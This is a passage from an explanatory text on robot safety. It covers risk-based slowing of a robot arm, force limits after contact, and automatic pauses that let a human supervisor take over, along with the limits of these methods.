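When the time available is shorter than a human response, only the machine can prevent the failure. *PREFAIL* ran its robot arm at full speed when the predicted risk was zero and slowed it in proportion as the risk rose. The run that had dropped its object after 0.86 s then succeeded in 1.3 s, only 0.1 s longer than planned and at least 0.5 s faster than slowing down throughout. This is one example, not a measured success rate, but it shows how automatic slowing can avoid most of the delay of running slowly all the time.

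A force limit works in a similar way after contact. In the earlier example of a hard surface, the force rises by 500 N per second. A controller that stops the arm within 10 ms of contact keeps the force to at most 5 N, while a person who takes 0.5 s would let it reach 250 N, far beyond the assumed damage limit. The controller can respond only to forces its sensors measure, so it may not protect something the gripper is about to drop.

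An automatic stop can also give the supervisor time to take over. If the robot can pause safely, the point of no return stops approaching, and the person can study the situation before taking control. Hoque's simulator did this by waiting for a key press. Podolinsky and colleagues demonstrated a pause on a real robot. When the failure score passed a threshold, the arm stopped, a correction moved it towards the object it was about to miss, and the policy then completed the task. They did not measure how reliably this works.

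Like any other alarm, a pause comes too late if the detector is late, and false alarms interrupt good runs. Kim and colleagues describe interventions triggered by a robot's uncertainty as immature. Pausing also doesn't help when stopping is itself dangerous, as it can be for a robot in mid-stride. But where a robot can stop safely and the detector catches the problem early enough, the supervisor no longer has to react within a second or two to prevent harm.
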